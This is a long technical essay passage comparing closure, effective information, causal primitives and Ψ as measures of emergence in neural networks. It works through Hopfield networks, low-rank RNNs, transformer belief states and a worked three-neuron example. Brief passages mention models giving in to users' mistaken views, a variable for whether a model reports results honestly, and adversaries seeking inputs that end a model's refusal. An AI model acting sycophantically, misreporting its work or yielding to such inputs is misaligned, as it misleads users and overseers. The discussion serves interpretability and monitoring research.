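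Balduzzi connected two eight-cell networks so that A affected B but not the reverse. B began in a stored pattern. A settled into the mirror image of that pattern and, over a few steps, pushed B into the mirror image too. When the push was strongest, B's state carried 6.89 bits of information about A and 1.96 bits about B's own previous state. Once B had settled again, the figures were 0.31 and 2.42 bits.

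The excess information of the whole network was negative in every case. Balduzzi compared a network resting in a stored pattern to a blank patch in the Game of Life and did not count it as an emergent process. The groups of cells with the highest excess information were all pairs, except during the push, when groups of five appeared. Balduzzi concluded that the transitions between memories were the most interesting emergent behaviour.

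This is consistent with the closure result, because closure doesn't require the cells to do more together than separately. In a resting memory, every cell supports the same pattern, which makes the cells redundant but also lets the network recover when a few of them are wrong.

### Low-rank recurrent networks

The Hopfield derivation works because the weight matrix is built from a few patterns. The same step applies to any recurrent network whose weights have low rank, meaning that they can be written as W = MNᵀ, where M and N each have only a few columns. If the network's rule is x′ = φ(MNᵀx), define κ = Nᵀx. Then

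κ′ = Nᵀφ(Mκ)

The next κ depends only on the present κ, for any function φ. A rank-2 network of a thousand units therefore has a closed description in two numbers. Because this closure follows from the weights, it holds for every state, including states that never occur in recorded data.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) gives a similar equation for networks that run in continuous time and receive inputs. Activity outside the directions supplied by M and the inputs fades. Once it has gone, κ is closed, provided the inputs are known.

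Unlike the overlaps in a Hopfield network, κ can have a simpler ε-machine than the full network. For example, two tanh units with M = (1, 3) and N = (2, −1) give κ′ = 2 tanh κ − tanh 3κ, which is zero when κ is 0 or about 0.48. Both values have the same macro future, in which κ stays at zero. But the next activities of the two units are (0, 0) if κ is 0 and (0.45, 0.89) if κ is about 0.48, so the micro ε-machine needs a separate state for each value. This doesn't happen in the Hopfield network, because the patterns that define the overlaps also determine the next state.

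Trained networks rarely have exactly low-rank weights. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on tasks inspired by neuroscience. They found that low-rank matrices could describe the changes in the weights, although nothing in the training method required this. In a simpler linear network they could solve mathematically, the low rank came from the small number of dimensions in the task.

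However, if training adds a low-rank change MNᵀ to random initial weights W₀, the full weights aren't low-rank. The network's rule becomes x′ = φ(W₀x + MNᵀx), and κ no longer determines the next state. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, 2017) shows that networks with a random part and a small structured part can still have low-dimensional dynamics. But *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) points out that the random part prevents researchers from writing those dynamics directly as a low-dimensional system. Low-dimensional activity is therefore weaker evidence for a high-level description than closure is.

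Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, removed connections at random from low-rank networks, which formally makes the weight matrix full-rank. The resulting matrix had a few isolated eigenvalues, which reflect its structure, and a continuous cloud of others. Even for an exactly low-rank linear network, an equivalent model with hidden variables can need up to twice as many dimensions as the network's rank, according to *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (2021). The number depends on how much the directions the network reads from overlap with those it writes to.

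Researchers can also fit a small circuit to a trained network's activity. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* derives the relation QᵀWQ = w, where W contains the large network's recurrent weights, w contains the small circuit's, and Q maps the circuit's few nodes into the large network. This lets researchers compare the fitted circuit with the large network's actual connections. A good fit to recorded activity would not show that the circuit predicts what the network does from other states.

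One could test closure directly by starting from a recorded state, changing the activity in a direction that κ ignores, and running the network for one step. The size of the resulting change in κ, relative to its normal variation, would measure how far the network is from closure. No one appears to have published such a measurement for a trained recurrent network.

### A closed description of training

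Closure can also apply to training, with the weights as the microstate. In *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (October 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues proved that a set of macro variables is exactly closed if and only if all weight settings with the same macro values give those variables the same rate of change. This is the continuous, deterministic counterpart of the test for strong lumpability.

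Their simplest example is a network with two weights, a and w, whose output is u = aw and whose target is 2. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but under gradient descent the output initially rises at a rate of 2 from the first setting and 4.25 from the second, so the output alone is not closed. Adding the quantity K = a² + w² makes the description closed, but it then has two numbers, as many as the network has weights.

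Wang and colleagues reduced a larger network, with 240 hidden ReLU units and 720 parameters, to 15 numbers. They trained the network to fit three data points and grouped the units by which of the three inputs activated them. For each of the three groups, they kept five averages of products of the units' weights and biases, such as the average of output weight times input weight. The equations for these 15 numbers reproduced the full network's outputs during training with an error of about 10⁻¹³. A common approximation that treats K, or its equivalent in larger networks, as constant became less accurate as training went on.

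The 15 equations are exact only while no unit switches on or off for any of the three inputs. When a unit switches, its weights move with it to another group, and the averages alone don't show what those weights are or when the switch will happen. Wang and colleagues checked that no unit switched during their short run. They don't claim that the same five averages work for smooth activation functions such as GELU.

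The reduction also depends on which outputs the macro variables have to predict. The 15 numbers determine the outputs for three inputs. For a broad family of these networks with m hidden units and 3m parameters, Wang and colleagues prove that any smooth macrostate that determines the output for every input must contain at least 2m numbers. A small closed description of training on chosen examples therefore doesn't imply a small description of everything the network has learned.

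### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics has had more influence on the study of what transformers represent about their data. Suppose a source produces tokens while moving between hidden states. An observer who knows the source's rules can work out the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far. These probabilities form a belief state, which contains all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones.

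*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token would represent these beliefs. The belief states of one source, Mess3, form a fractal. A linear projection of the activations in the transformer's final layer closely reproduced the fractal.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to data from two interacting agents, each a simple random automaton that receives the other's output. It proves that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about the two agents can keep tracking them separately. For ten components with three hidden states each, storing separate beliefs takes 20 numbers, compared with 59,048 for a joint belief.

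The trained transformer used the arrangement that needs fewer dimensions. Linear probes, which read a quantity from the activations as a weighted sum, recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different token sequence would have produced. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to those correct for the new belief, although some other processes were harder to steer. They also found that coarse-graining the tokens can break the separation and make the transformer use more dimensions, much as a coarser record can need a larger ε-machine.

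These experiments are good evidence that the transformers represent and use the predictive states of their data, but they don't test whether the transformers have closed macro levels of their own. If tokens come from the source, the next belief depends only on the present belief and the next token. Once the present belief is known, earlier tokens don't help predict the next token, and neither do the transformer's activations, because they are a function of the tokens it has read. The beliefs are therefore informationally closed because of how the source works. Even a network with random weights would pass a test of informational closure if some function of its activations, however complicated, recovered the beliefs.

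In a transformer, activations after the last layer affect the next-token prediction, but the computations at later tokens don't use them. Changing a belief state there can therefore alter the next belief state only by changing which token the transformer produces. To show that one belief state leads to the next inside the network, researchers would have to intervene on earlier layers and follow the effect across tokens while keeping the text fixed.

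### Obstacles in large models

Estimating ε-machines is especially hard for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token pasts, and the models use far longer ones. Matches are even rarer among activations, which are continuous and almost never exactly the same for two pasts. Researchers would have to decide how similar the predictions from two pasts must be for those pasts to belong to the same causal state, and the number of states would depend on that choice.

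The theory's assumption of constant statistics also fails if each layer is a time step. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) treats a trained network as a sequence of different rules, hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ), and uses each layer's activations and their effect on the output to estimate how many dimensions that layer needs. A definition of closure for such a network would need a separate grouping of states for each layer, and states in the same group at one layer would have to lead to the same group at the next.

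*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) gives an exact condition for replacing each group of neurons with a single neuron without changing the network's output. Neurons in the same group must have the same bias and activation function, and the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, two hidden neurons with identical biases, activation functions and incoming weights always have the same activity, so one neuron can replace both if its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. Training is unlikely to produce many exact matches, so the condition would need an approximate version.

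A macro variable might also look closed in activity recorded while a model solves mathematics problems but not while it writes code, because the model uses distinctions in writing code that it never used in the mathematics. For low-rank networks, researchers can avoid this problem by deriving closure from the weights, but no comparable derivation is available for a large transformer.

### An approximate test in language models

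As of early December 2026, no preprint appears to have tested computational closure directly in a trained model. The closest work, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), tests an approximate form of information closure. Their microstate was a middle layer's activations for all tokens so far. They trained an encoder to compress this growing record into 128 numbers and a second network to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones.

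They tested the method on two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Pythia-160M, with mathematics problems and children's stories. The learned macrostate predicted its own next value with an R² between 0.91 and 0.98. The best alternatives, which included the raw activations and their 128 main directions of variation, scored between 0.57 and 0.79.

The step from self-prediction to closure relies on determinism. If the model always chooses its most probable token, the complete microstate should determine the next macrostate. Any remaining error in self-prediction then comes either from an imperfect predictor or from information in the microstate that the macrostate lacks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge that sampling tokens randomly or changing the kind of text could weaken the result.

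A high R² can also come from slow change alone. For example, if a running average gives each new value a weight of 1%, its present value predicts the next one with an R² of 0.98, even when the new values are pure noise. The learned encoder can compute such averages because it reads all the earlier tokens, while the alternatives read only the activations at the present token. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included a method trained to find slowly changing features, which scored no higher than the main directions of variation. But that method also worked from single tokens, so a running average of the activations would be a fairer comparison.

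Researchers could measure closure better by training another network to predict the next macrostate from the full microstate and comparing the two networks' errors. This would estimate the transfer entropy that Barnett and Seth use, and would also work when the model samples tokens at random. Researchers could also measure how well each network predicts the change in the macrostate, which would remove most of the advantage of slow variables.

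The macrostates seem to capture something about how the models work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted them into 64 clusters, many of which matched recognizable phases of reasoning, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, GPT-OSS-20B normally added them one at a time. Pushing its activations towards a cluster associated with recalling formulas made it use n(n+1)/2 instead. In a larger test, pushing towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity produced the expected behaviour in 30 of 33 prompts.

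These interventions show that the macrostates are useful for control, but they don't test closure, because they don't compare different sets of activations that give the same macrostate.

A nearly closed level may also leave out what a researcher wants to know. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict, early in a response, whether a model would give in to a user's mistaken or opposing view. Macrostates trained only to predict themselves did better than chance, but the predictions were considerably more accurate when the training objective also included this behaviour.

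## The measures compared on a network of three neurons

Effective information (EI), the causal primitives score (CP), Ψ and closure can lead to different conclusions about the same system, even when all its transition probabilities are known. A network of three on-off neurons is small enough to show this exactly. At each step, each neuron independently takes the current majority state with probability 0.9 and the opposite state with probability 0.1. The network has eight microstates. The macro variable is the majority state, which is on if at least two neurons are on.

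| Next state | Probability if the majority is on | Probability if it is off |
|---|---|---|
| All three on | 0.729 | 0.001 |
| Each state with two on | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Each state with one on | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| None on | 0.001 | 0.729 |

The majority flips only if at least two neurons make an error, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The majority is therefore much more reliable than any single neuron. Engineers protect messages the same way, by sending each bit three times and taking a vote.

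### Effective information: a small loss

Four of the eight microstates have the majority on, so setting all eight equally often sets the majority on in half the trials. The next state is then all on with probability 0.365, all off with probability 0.365, and each of the six mixed states with probability 0.045. This distribution has an entropy of 2.269 bits. Once the present state is known, the three independent errors leave 3 × 0.469 = 1.407 bits of uncertainty about the next state, so the micro EI is 2.269 − 1.407 = 0.862 bits. The majority behaves like a two-state system that switches with probability 0.028, so the macro EI is 1 − 0.184 = 0.816 bits.

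EI therefore falls by 0.047 bits, and there is no causal emergence. Information is lost because the majority alone doesn't show the margin of the next vote, which helps identify the previous majority. If all three neurons agree at the next step, the probability that the previous majority was the same is 99.9%, but if they split two to one, it is 90%. A macro variable that counts the active neurons preserves the margin, and its EI is the full 0.862 bits.

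No grouping can have a higher EI than that. The present state affects the next one only through the majority, and the two majorities have mirror-image effects, so the most informative trials are those that set each majority half the time. The micro trials already do this. The network corrects errors, which is what Hoel attributes causal emergence to, but grouping its states doesn't raise EI because the majority can also be computed from the microstate.

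### CP: a large gain

Dividing EI by its maximum reverses the result. At the micro level, determinism is 0.531 and degeneracy is 0.244, so CP is 0.287. At the macro level, CP is 0.816, because EI falls by only about 5% while its maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. Counting the active neurons gives an intermediate score of 0.431. The version of CP based on sufficiency and necessity also rises from the micro to the macro level, from 0.31 to 0.89.

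*Engineering Emergence* defends setting the states of each scale equally often, arguing that grouping the micro trials instead would give the macro level only an observational distribution. The choice makes no difference here, because the majority is on in half the trials either way. So Causal Emergence 2.0 gives a large gain on the same trials for which the original theory gives a loss.

Hoel's shortcut based on singular values does badly on this network. The transition matrix has only two nonzero singular values, 1.493 and 1.477, and the formula σ₂ − γ* gives an estimated gain of 1.27. The gain cannot be that large, because CP cannot exceed 1. The estimate is too high because most transitions lead to two of the eight states, which pushes the second singular value above 1.

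### Closure: an exact match

All four microstates with the same majority have identical rows in the transition matrix, so the majority is strongly lumpable and informationally closed. The current microstate and the current majority each carry 0.816 bits about the next majority, so knowing the microstate adds nothing once the majority is known. EI was higher at the micro level because it measures how well each level predicts its own next state, whereas closure compares how well both levels predict the next majority.

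The micro ε-machine has two causal states, one for each majority, and they match the two causal states of the macro ε-machine. By the classification in *Software in the natural world*, the two levels are computationally equivalent. The majority is a shorter description of everything the network does from one step to the next.

A single neuron fails the test because its present state carries 0.338 bits about its next state, while the full microstate carries 0.531 bits. A longer record of the neuron's states helps predict its next state, but is never enough to identify the present majority with certainty.

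Small differences in error probability can also break exact closure. Suppose each neuron's error probability were 0.12 after a two-to-one vote and 0.1 after a unanimous one. The majority would then flip with probability 0.040 or 0.028 respectively, so it would no longer be closed, even though knowing the vote would add less than 0.001 bits to the prediction. Hoel's consistency check would also reject the majority. For a trained network, it is more useful to measure how far a description is from closure than to test whether it is exactly closed.

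### Ψ: a negative score that settles nothing

Ψ compares the majority with the neurons taken one at a time. When the network runs freely, each neuron matches the present majority 91% of the time and the next majority 88.7% of the time. It therefore carries 0.491 bits about the next majority, and the three neurons' separate contributions add up to 1.474 bits:

Ψ = 0.816 − 1.474 = −0.66 bits

A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence, because the agreement that makes the vote reliable also lowers Ψ. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a physical model with two parts, where Ψ falls and eventually becomes negative as the interaction grows stronger.

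The first correction proposed by Sas and colleagues adds back twice the information that all three neurons share. Under the minimum rule this is 2 × 0.491 bits, which raises the score to +0.32, and the remaining correction does not change it. The positive score depends on accepting how the minimum rule classifies information. The rule counts all the information a single neuron carries as shared, even though the neurons make their errors independently. Two neurons together carry 0.669 bits, more than either alone, and the rule counts all of the extra as synergy.

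Setting the network to each of its eight microstates equally often makes Ψ positive without any correction. The neurons now disagree in three quarters of the trials, compared with 27% when the network runs freely. Each neuron carries only 0.167 bits about the next majority, so Ψ is 0.816 − 0.502 = +0.31 bits, which is enough to establish emergence by the original criterion.

Mediano and colleagues say that predictive and interventionist readings of their measures coincide when researchers have measured all the relevant variables. This network meets that condition, and its transition probabilities are the same in both calculations. The sign of Ψ still depends on how often each state occurs, so the interventionist reading doesn't determine which distribution to use.

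### The same network without errors

If the neurons never make errors, they all agree after one step and stay that way. The table compares the two versions, assuming that the error-free network is equally likely to end up all on or all off.

| Measure | Error probability 0.1 | No errors |
|---|---|---|
| EI, micro to macro (bits) | 0.86 to 0.82 | 1 to 1 |
| CP, micro to macro | 0.29 to 0.82 | 0.33 to 1 |
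| Bits the micro past adds about later majorities | 0 | 0 |
| Causal states, micro and macro | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Ψ, running freely (bits) | −0.66 | −2 |
| Ψ, running freely, corrected with the minimum rule (bits) | +0.32 | 0 |
| Ψ, microstates set equally often (bits) | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Without errors, this network has the same EI and CP values as Hoel's block system, although the network is deterministic and the block system moves at random within each group. In the network, the whole gain in CP comes from removing degeneracy.

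The corrected Ψ falls to zero because, once the network has settled, each neuron alone predicts the next majority perfectly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* states the general principle that perfectly synchronized parts can provide only redundant information. The corrected score is therefore higher for the network that retains its one bit less reliably.

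### Which results survive a change of description

We can also describe each of the eight microstates by its majority and the neuron, if any, that differs from it. There are two possible majorities and four possibilities for the differing neuron (none, or one of the three), which makes eight combinations, one for each microstate. The network stays the same, and we can translate either description into the other.

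A one-to-one recoding of this kind doesn't change closure, because closure depends on which pasts lead to the same predictions and not on how we label them. It doesn't change EI or CP either, as long as the states are discrete, since it only reorders the rows and columns of the transition matrix. But if we treat the majority and the dissenter as the parts, Ψ becomes zero and the majority no longer counts as emergent. The majority is then itself one of the parts and carries all 0.816 bits, while the dissenter carries none.

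Adding an irrelevant part has a different effect. Suppose a fourth neuron switches on and off at random and the other three ignore it.

| Description | Majority closed? | Micro EI (bits) | Micro CP | Ψ, running freely (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons | Yes | 0.86 | 0.29 | −0.66 |
| Majority and dissenter | Yes | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Three neurons and a random fourth | Yes | 0.86 | 0.22 | −0.66 |

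The fourth neuron lowers the micro CP, which raises the apparent gain at the macro level from 0.53 to 0.60. It leaves Ψ unchanged, but the first correction no longer has any effect because no information about the majority is common to all four neurons. The second correction restores the score of +0.32.

Mediano and colleagues defend the dependence on parts. They argue that their theory concerns the relation between a whole and its parts, so its result should change when the parts do. This is reasonable when there is an independent reason to choose one division over another. For example, an experimenter can disconnect the second neuron but not "the dissenter". But someone who divides a network differently for equally good reasons may still get a different answer.

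EI loses its invariance when the units are continuous. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) describes EI as essentially a function of the transition matrix, but for continuous units the researcher has to construct that matrix by choosing a range and a set of bins. Take a unit that copies its input between −1 and 1 and outputs −1 or 1 for anything beyond. If we know the exact input and sort the output into equal bins, the results are:

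| Range of inputs | EI with 8 output bins | EI with 16 output bins |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| −10 to 10 | 1.50 bits | 1.67 bits |

With the wider range, nine tenths of the trials push the unit to one of its limits, so finer bins add little information. Even a one-to-one rescaling affects the result, because inputs spread evenly on one scale are not spread evenly on another. Closure does not depend on these choices in principle, although an estimate of it from binned recordings would.

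### Does closure show that a level contributes anything?

Hoel argues that closure and lumpability identify only valid compressions, meaning descriptions that preserve the micro dynamics, and don't measure what a level adds to the system's causal workings. In one of his own systems, for example, the coarsest level on the path he chose is completely consistent with the micro level but adds nothing to those workings.

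The three-neuron network partly supports him. Any grouping of states that keeps the two majorities separate is closed. There are 225 such groupings, including the full microstate, the count of active neurons and the majority. Another closed variable records only whether the vote is unanimous. This variable is noise, because the next vote is unanimous with probability 0.73 whatever the present state. All of these variables pass a closure test, but CP is 0.82 for the majority, 0.43 for the count, 0.29 for the microstate and 0 for the unanimity variable.

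However, Rosas and colleagues don't rely on closure alone. The noise has an ε-machine with a single state, so their theory already classes it as trivial. The theory also assigns the same two-state machine to the 225 other groupings and counts them as one computation. But it gives no reason to prefer the majority to the full list of neurons. CP does prefer the majority, on grounds of economy. The majority carries exactly as much information as the microstate about both the next majority and the next microstate, so "contribution" is a strong word for what the score measures.

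Hoel also objects to theories built on mutual information, because causation should not depend on how varied the recorded data are. He gives the example of a ring of gates that each copy the previous one. Every gate fully controls the next, but the mutual information depends entirely on how varied the starting state is. The same problem arises if someone records the error-free network only after all three neurons have settled into the on state. Every observed information score is then zero, and the majority passes the closure test only because it is constant.

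This is a good objection to drawing causal conclusions from recordings. It is weaker against closure derived from the transition probabilities, because that closure holds here for every distribution of starting states. It is stronger against Ψ, whose sign changes with the distribution. The objection can't be to mutual information as such, because the entropy-based CP is mutual information under uniform settings, divided by its maximum.

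Rosas and colleagues object that information measures can detect emergence without showing how it arises. A score might indicate that a recurrent network has emergent dynamics, they say, but not which properties of those dynamics are responsible. This applies to Ψ, which Rosas helped to develop. The ε-machine shows that the network stores one bit and flips it with probability 0.028, which can't be learned from the scores of −0.66 and +0.31.

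The complaint is weaker against Hoel, because his method constructs a macro transition matrix before scoring it. For the majority, that matrix has the same two states and flip probability as the ε-machine. Neither the matrix nor the ε-machine explains how the neurons keep the bit. A single neuron that copied its own state with an error probability of 0.028 would produce the same two-state machine without any voting. The vote appears only in the wiring and the definition of the macro variable, both of which the researcher had to supply. Rosas and colleagues call their theory a first step towards characterizing mechanisms, which seems about right.

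## What a positive result would license in explaining a trained network

If researchers find a closed macro variable in a trained network, or one with a much higher causal score than the network's units, they have established a fact about how the network's states follow one another. Using that fact to explain what the network does requires a further argument, which is different for closure than for a high score.

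### From closure to a complete explanation

The argument from closure has four steps:

1. The macro variable is informationally closed.
2. Micro detail therefore adds nothing to predicting the variable for someone who knows its past. If the system is fully observed and the grouping is strongly lumpable, micro detail adds nothing to controlling it either.
3. An explanation need cite only what makes a difference to the outcome.
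4. An explanation that cites only the macro variable is therefore complete for questions about that variable's future.

Philosophers of science have reached a similar position without information theory. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, bases the autonomy of higher-level explanations on "conditional irrelevance": lower-level details stop mattering once the higher-level facts are fixed. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, adds that autonomy comes in degrees, since some lower-level details may still matter while others do not. In the two-chamber gas, the molecules are relevant because moving one to the other chamber changes the count. But once the count is fixed, which molecules are on the left makes no difference to later counts.

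Woodward argues that an explanation has to show what depends on what, so a network's weights can leave its behavior unexplained even though they imply everything it will do. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, yet in the mid-1950s he said he did not understand superconductivity. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it by showing what it depends on. An engineer who has only a network's weights similarly lacks an account of what the network's behavior depends on.

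A harder problem, raised by Franklin-Hall (2016) in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, is that citing only what makes a difference can favour descriptions so abstract that they are virtually vacuous. Causal states are vulnerable to this objection because they are defined by the futures they predict. For example, "The network answered yes because it was in a state that leads to yes" cites only what made the difference, but doesn't explain the answer. An ε-machine does better if it has several states and we can identify the present one independently of the future it predicts, as we can from the overlaps in a Hopfield network. We can then work out which memory the network would have retrieved from a different starting pattern.

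Closure shows that a high-level explanation is complete without micro detail, but not that adding the detail would make it worse. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026), responding to Kim's exclusion argument, points out that a higher-level cause can make a difference and still be redundant.

### From a higher score to a better causal explanation

Hoel argues, without relying on closure, from the idea that a good causal explanation identifies a cause that is both sufficient and necessary for its effect. The causal primitives score (CP) rises with sufficiency and necessity, as does effective information (EI) for a fixed number of states, so a level with a higher score should offer better causal explanations. Hoel accepts that the macro level can be reduced to the micro level, but says the reduction loses information about causation.

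In one of his examples, a signal arrives at a neuron. Because molecules move randomly, the signal cannot guarantee an exact exchange of ions, but it can guarantee that the neuron fires. The macro description therefore seems to contain a stronger causal relationship than the micro description.

As in the block system, though, the micro model also implies that firing is certain, because the probabilities of all the outcomes that count as firing add up to one. Hoel could answer that the micro model gives no reason to add up those outcomes rather than any others, whereas the score identifies a useful grouping. This is a good reason to use the score when nobody knows which groupings to look for.

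But the score averages over the whole system, while an engineer usually wants to explain a particular behaviour. In the system of two four-state cycles, for instance, merging each cycle raises CP but discards the position within it. If a network with these dynamics made an error at only one position, its highest-scoring description could not explain the error. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, judges explanatory power by the range of what-if questions an explanation lets us answer. By that standard, the unmerged description is better here despite its lower score.

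### Which questions a closed variable can answer

A closed variable can also leave out the behaviour of interest. Suppose one set of activations tracks a model's progress through a mathematics problem, while another determines whether the model reports its result honestly. If the two sets evolve independently, the progress variable can be perfectly closed yet carry no information about honesty. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how many bits of information about the behaviour the microstate provides beyond those the macrostate provides.

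If a closed description omits the behaviour researchers want to explain, they can add that behaviour to the macro variable and keep splitting macrostates until the description is closed again. This process always ends in a closed description, because the full microstate is closed, but the result may be large. For example, in a gas of four molecules, each in the left or right half of a box, the number of molecules on the left has five possible values. A closed description that also includes the position of one chosen molecule needs eight states, compared with sixteen for the full microstate. For a neural network, the size of the enlarged description would show how much micro detail an explanation of the behaviour requires.

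### Closure on new inputs

Safety researchers often want to know what a model will do on inputs unlike those they tested. Strong lumpability would help because, unlike weak lumpability, it holds for every distribution over the microstates.

A test on one distribution can sometimes establish strong lumpability. Rosas and colleagues cite a theorem about memoryless systems that have constant statistics, can get from any state to any other, and don't cycle with a fixed period. In such a system, the grouping is strongly lumpable if the microstate adds nothing to predictions made from the present macrostate. Exact closure of this kind can therefore fail on new inputs only if they produce microstates that were absent from the test or change the transition rule.

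Approximate closure is much less secure. Suppose a model is refusing a request, and the macrostate "refusing" contains two microstates. From the first, the model stops refusing at the next step with probability 0.01, and from the second with probability 0.5. The results depend on how common the second microstate is:

| | Test inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals in the second microstate | 0.1% | 50% |
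| Probability that the model stops refusing at the next step | 1.05% | 25.5% |
| Bits the microstate adds to the prediction | 0.002 | 0.28 |

On the test inputs, "refusing" looks almost perfectly closed. On the new inputs, the microstate adds about 120 times as much information, and the macro model badly underestimates how often the refusal will end. The second microstate's rarity in the test offers little protection, because someone trying to break a model's safeguards would look for inputs that produce it.

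If the network receives an input at every step, each possible input has its own transition matrix, and every matrix has to be strongly lumpable under the same grouping. Low-rank recurrent networks can meet this requirement, because their few macro variables are closed once the inputs are known. For a large transformer, researchers can test only a sample of inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, raise the same concern about causal abstraction, a method that matches the variables of an algorithm to parts of a network. A match may hold only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to find it. But they also cite some evidence that good matches generalize. In experiments, locating an algorithm's variables in a model helped predict the model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as a price comparison with the currency changed.

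### Small errors over many steps

*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures closure error by how much the result differs when the system's states are grouped before it runs rather than after, a discrepancy that Eberhardt and Lee pointed out. The smaller the discrepancy, the more autonomous the macro level is.

Even a small discrepancy can matter over a long run. Let ε be the largest error in the total probability that the macro model assigns to any set of next macrostates, whatever the present microstate. In the worst case, the probability that the network has departed from the macro model's predicted path within t steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ:

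| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

For example, a macro model might predict that a network will keep its current plan until the task is finished. If micro-level detail gives the network a 1% chance of abandoning the plan at each step, it will keep the plan for 100 steps only 37% of the time.

Errors don't always accumulate like this. If a macro variable switches between two values with probability 0.1 at each step, the effect of an earlier error shrinks by a fifth per step. With an error of 1% per step, the predicted probability of either value at a given time is never off by more than 5 percentage points. Accumulation is therefore most serious for variables with long memories, such as plans. These variables are also the most useful for explaining long stretches of behaviour.

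The same concern applies to the language-model macrostates of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, which predicted their own next values with an R² of up to 0.98. In a simple linear model with independent errors at each step, an R² of 0.98 at one token ahead falls to 0.13 at 100 tokens ahead. Researchers can prevent this decline by recalculating the macrostate from the network's activations at every token. That would work for monitoring a model, but the predictions would no longer be long-range or rely on the macro level alone.

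### Finding the variable and understanding it

Psychologists can study memory without learning quantum physics. Robertson argues that this practical independence is possible because the facts psychologists study are autonomous from the underlying physics. In a neural network, autonomous facts may exist without the practical independence. For example, the overlaps in a Hopfield network are closed, but a researcher needs the stored patterns and the state of every neuron to calculate them.

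This doesn't undermine an explanation once someone has found it, but it means that researchers may still have to study individual units even when closure holds, and anyone monitoring the variable may need access to all of them.

Closure also doesn't ensure that a person can understand the variable. Any one-to-one recoding of a closed variable is also closed. For example, we could replace a Hopfield network's five overlaps with five mixtures of them that let us recover the originals exactly. The mixtures would predict just as well, but we could no longer read off which memory the network was retrieving.

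Whether the unreadable version still explains anything depends on what explanations are for. Woodward allows that someone can display a derivation that humans cannot follow. Geiger and colleagues hold that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them. Their standard is more useful for an engineer deciding whether to trust a network, since a list of 128 unlabelled numbers would be little help in that decision.

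### Levels, real patterns and the word "emergence"

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Rosas and colleagues see a parallel with their own theory, and they say it provides an objective way to tell when a neural process implements a higher-level computation. They also use the theory to make precise the idea of multiple realisability, that different micro systems can run equivalent macro processes. A micro system's causal relations still limit which macro processes it can support, so they don't conclude that any process could run on any substrate.

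An ε-machine doesn't identify the problem being solved, which is the main difficulty with the comparison to Marr. A two-state machine that occasionally flips could be storing a vote or a thermostat setting. Closure is better suited to showing that two networks run the same process. Researchers could train two networks from different random starting weights, find a closed variable in each, and compare the ε-machines without matching individual neurons.

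Dewhurst interprets macro levels more modestly, as real patterns. Following the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, he requires a real pattern to support predictions and to encode some structure more efficiently than a state-by-state record. A useful closed variable can meet both conditions. Dewhurst adds that anyone who could track every microstate could in principle make the same predictions without the pattern.

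Robertson's account suggests the reply that even someone with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from micro detail once they knew the macro facts. Closure is therefore a fact about the network and not a product of our limitations, even if those limitations are why we need the macro description. Dewhurst could accept this, because Ladyman and Ross also treat the efficiency of a pattern as objective.

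Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to restrict the word "emergence" in language models to cases where successful performance comes with new coarse-grained representations inside the network. A sudden improvement on a test isn't enough, such as the well-known rise in accuracy on three-digit addition from 8% in a model with 13 billion parameters to 80% in one with 175 billion. They would also want to see internal variables that explain the improvement without the details of weights and activations.

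This requirement is sensible, and closure is one way to make it exact. But Krakauer and colleagues also hesitate to call a property emergent if extensive training has effectively programmed it into the network. Closure depends only on the network's present transition rule, so it can't settle whether such a property is emergent. If an engineer wrote the same weights by hand, the network would have the same closed levels. For explaining what the network does now, its history matters less than Krakauer and colleagues' wording suggests.

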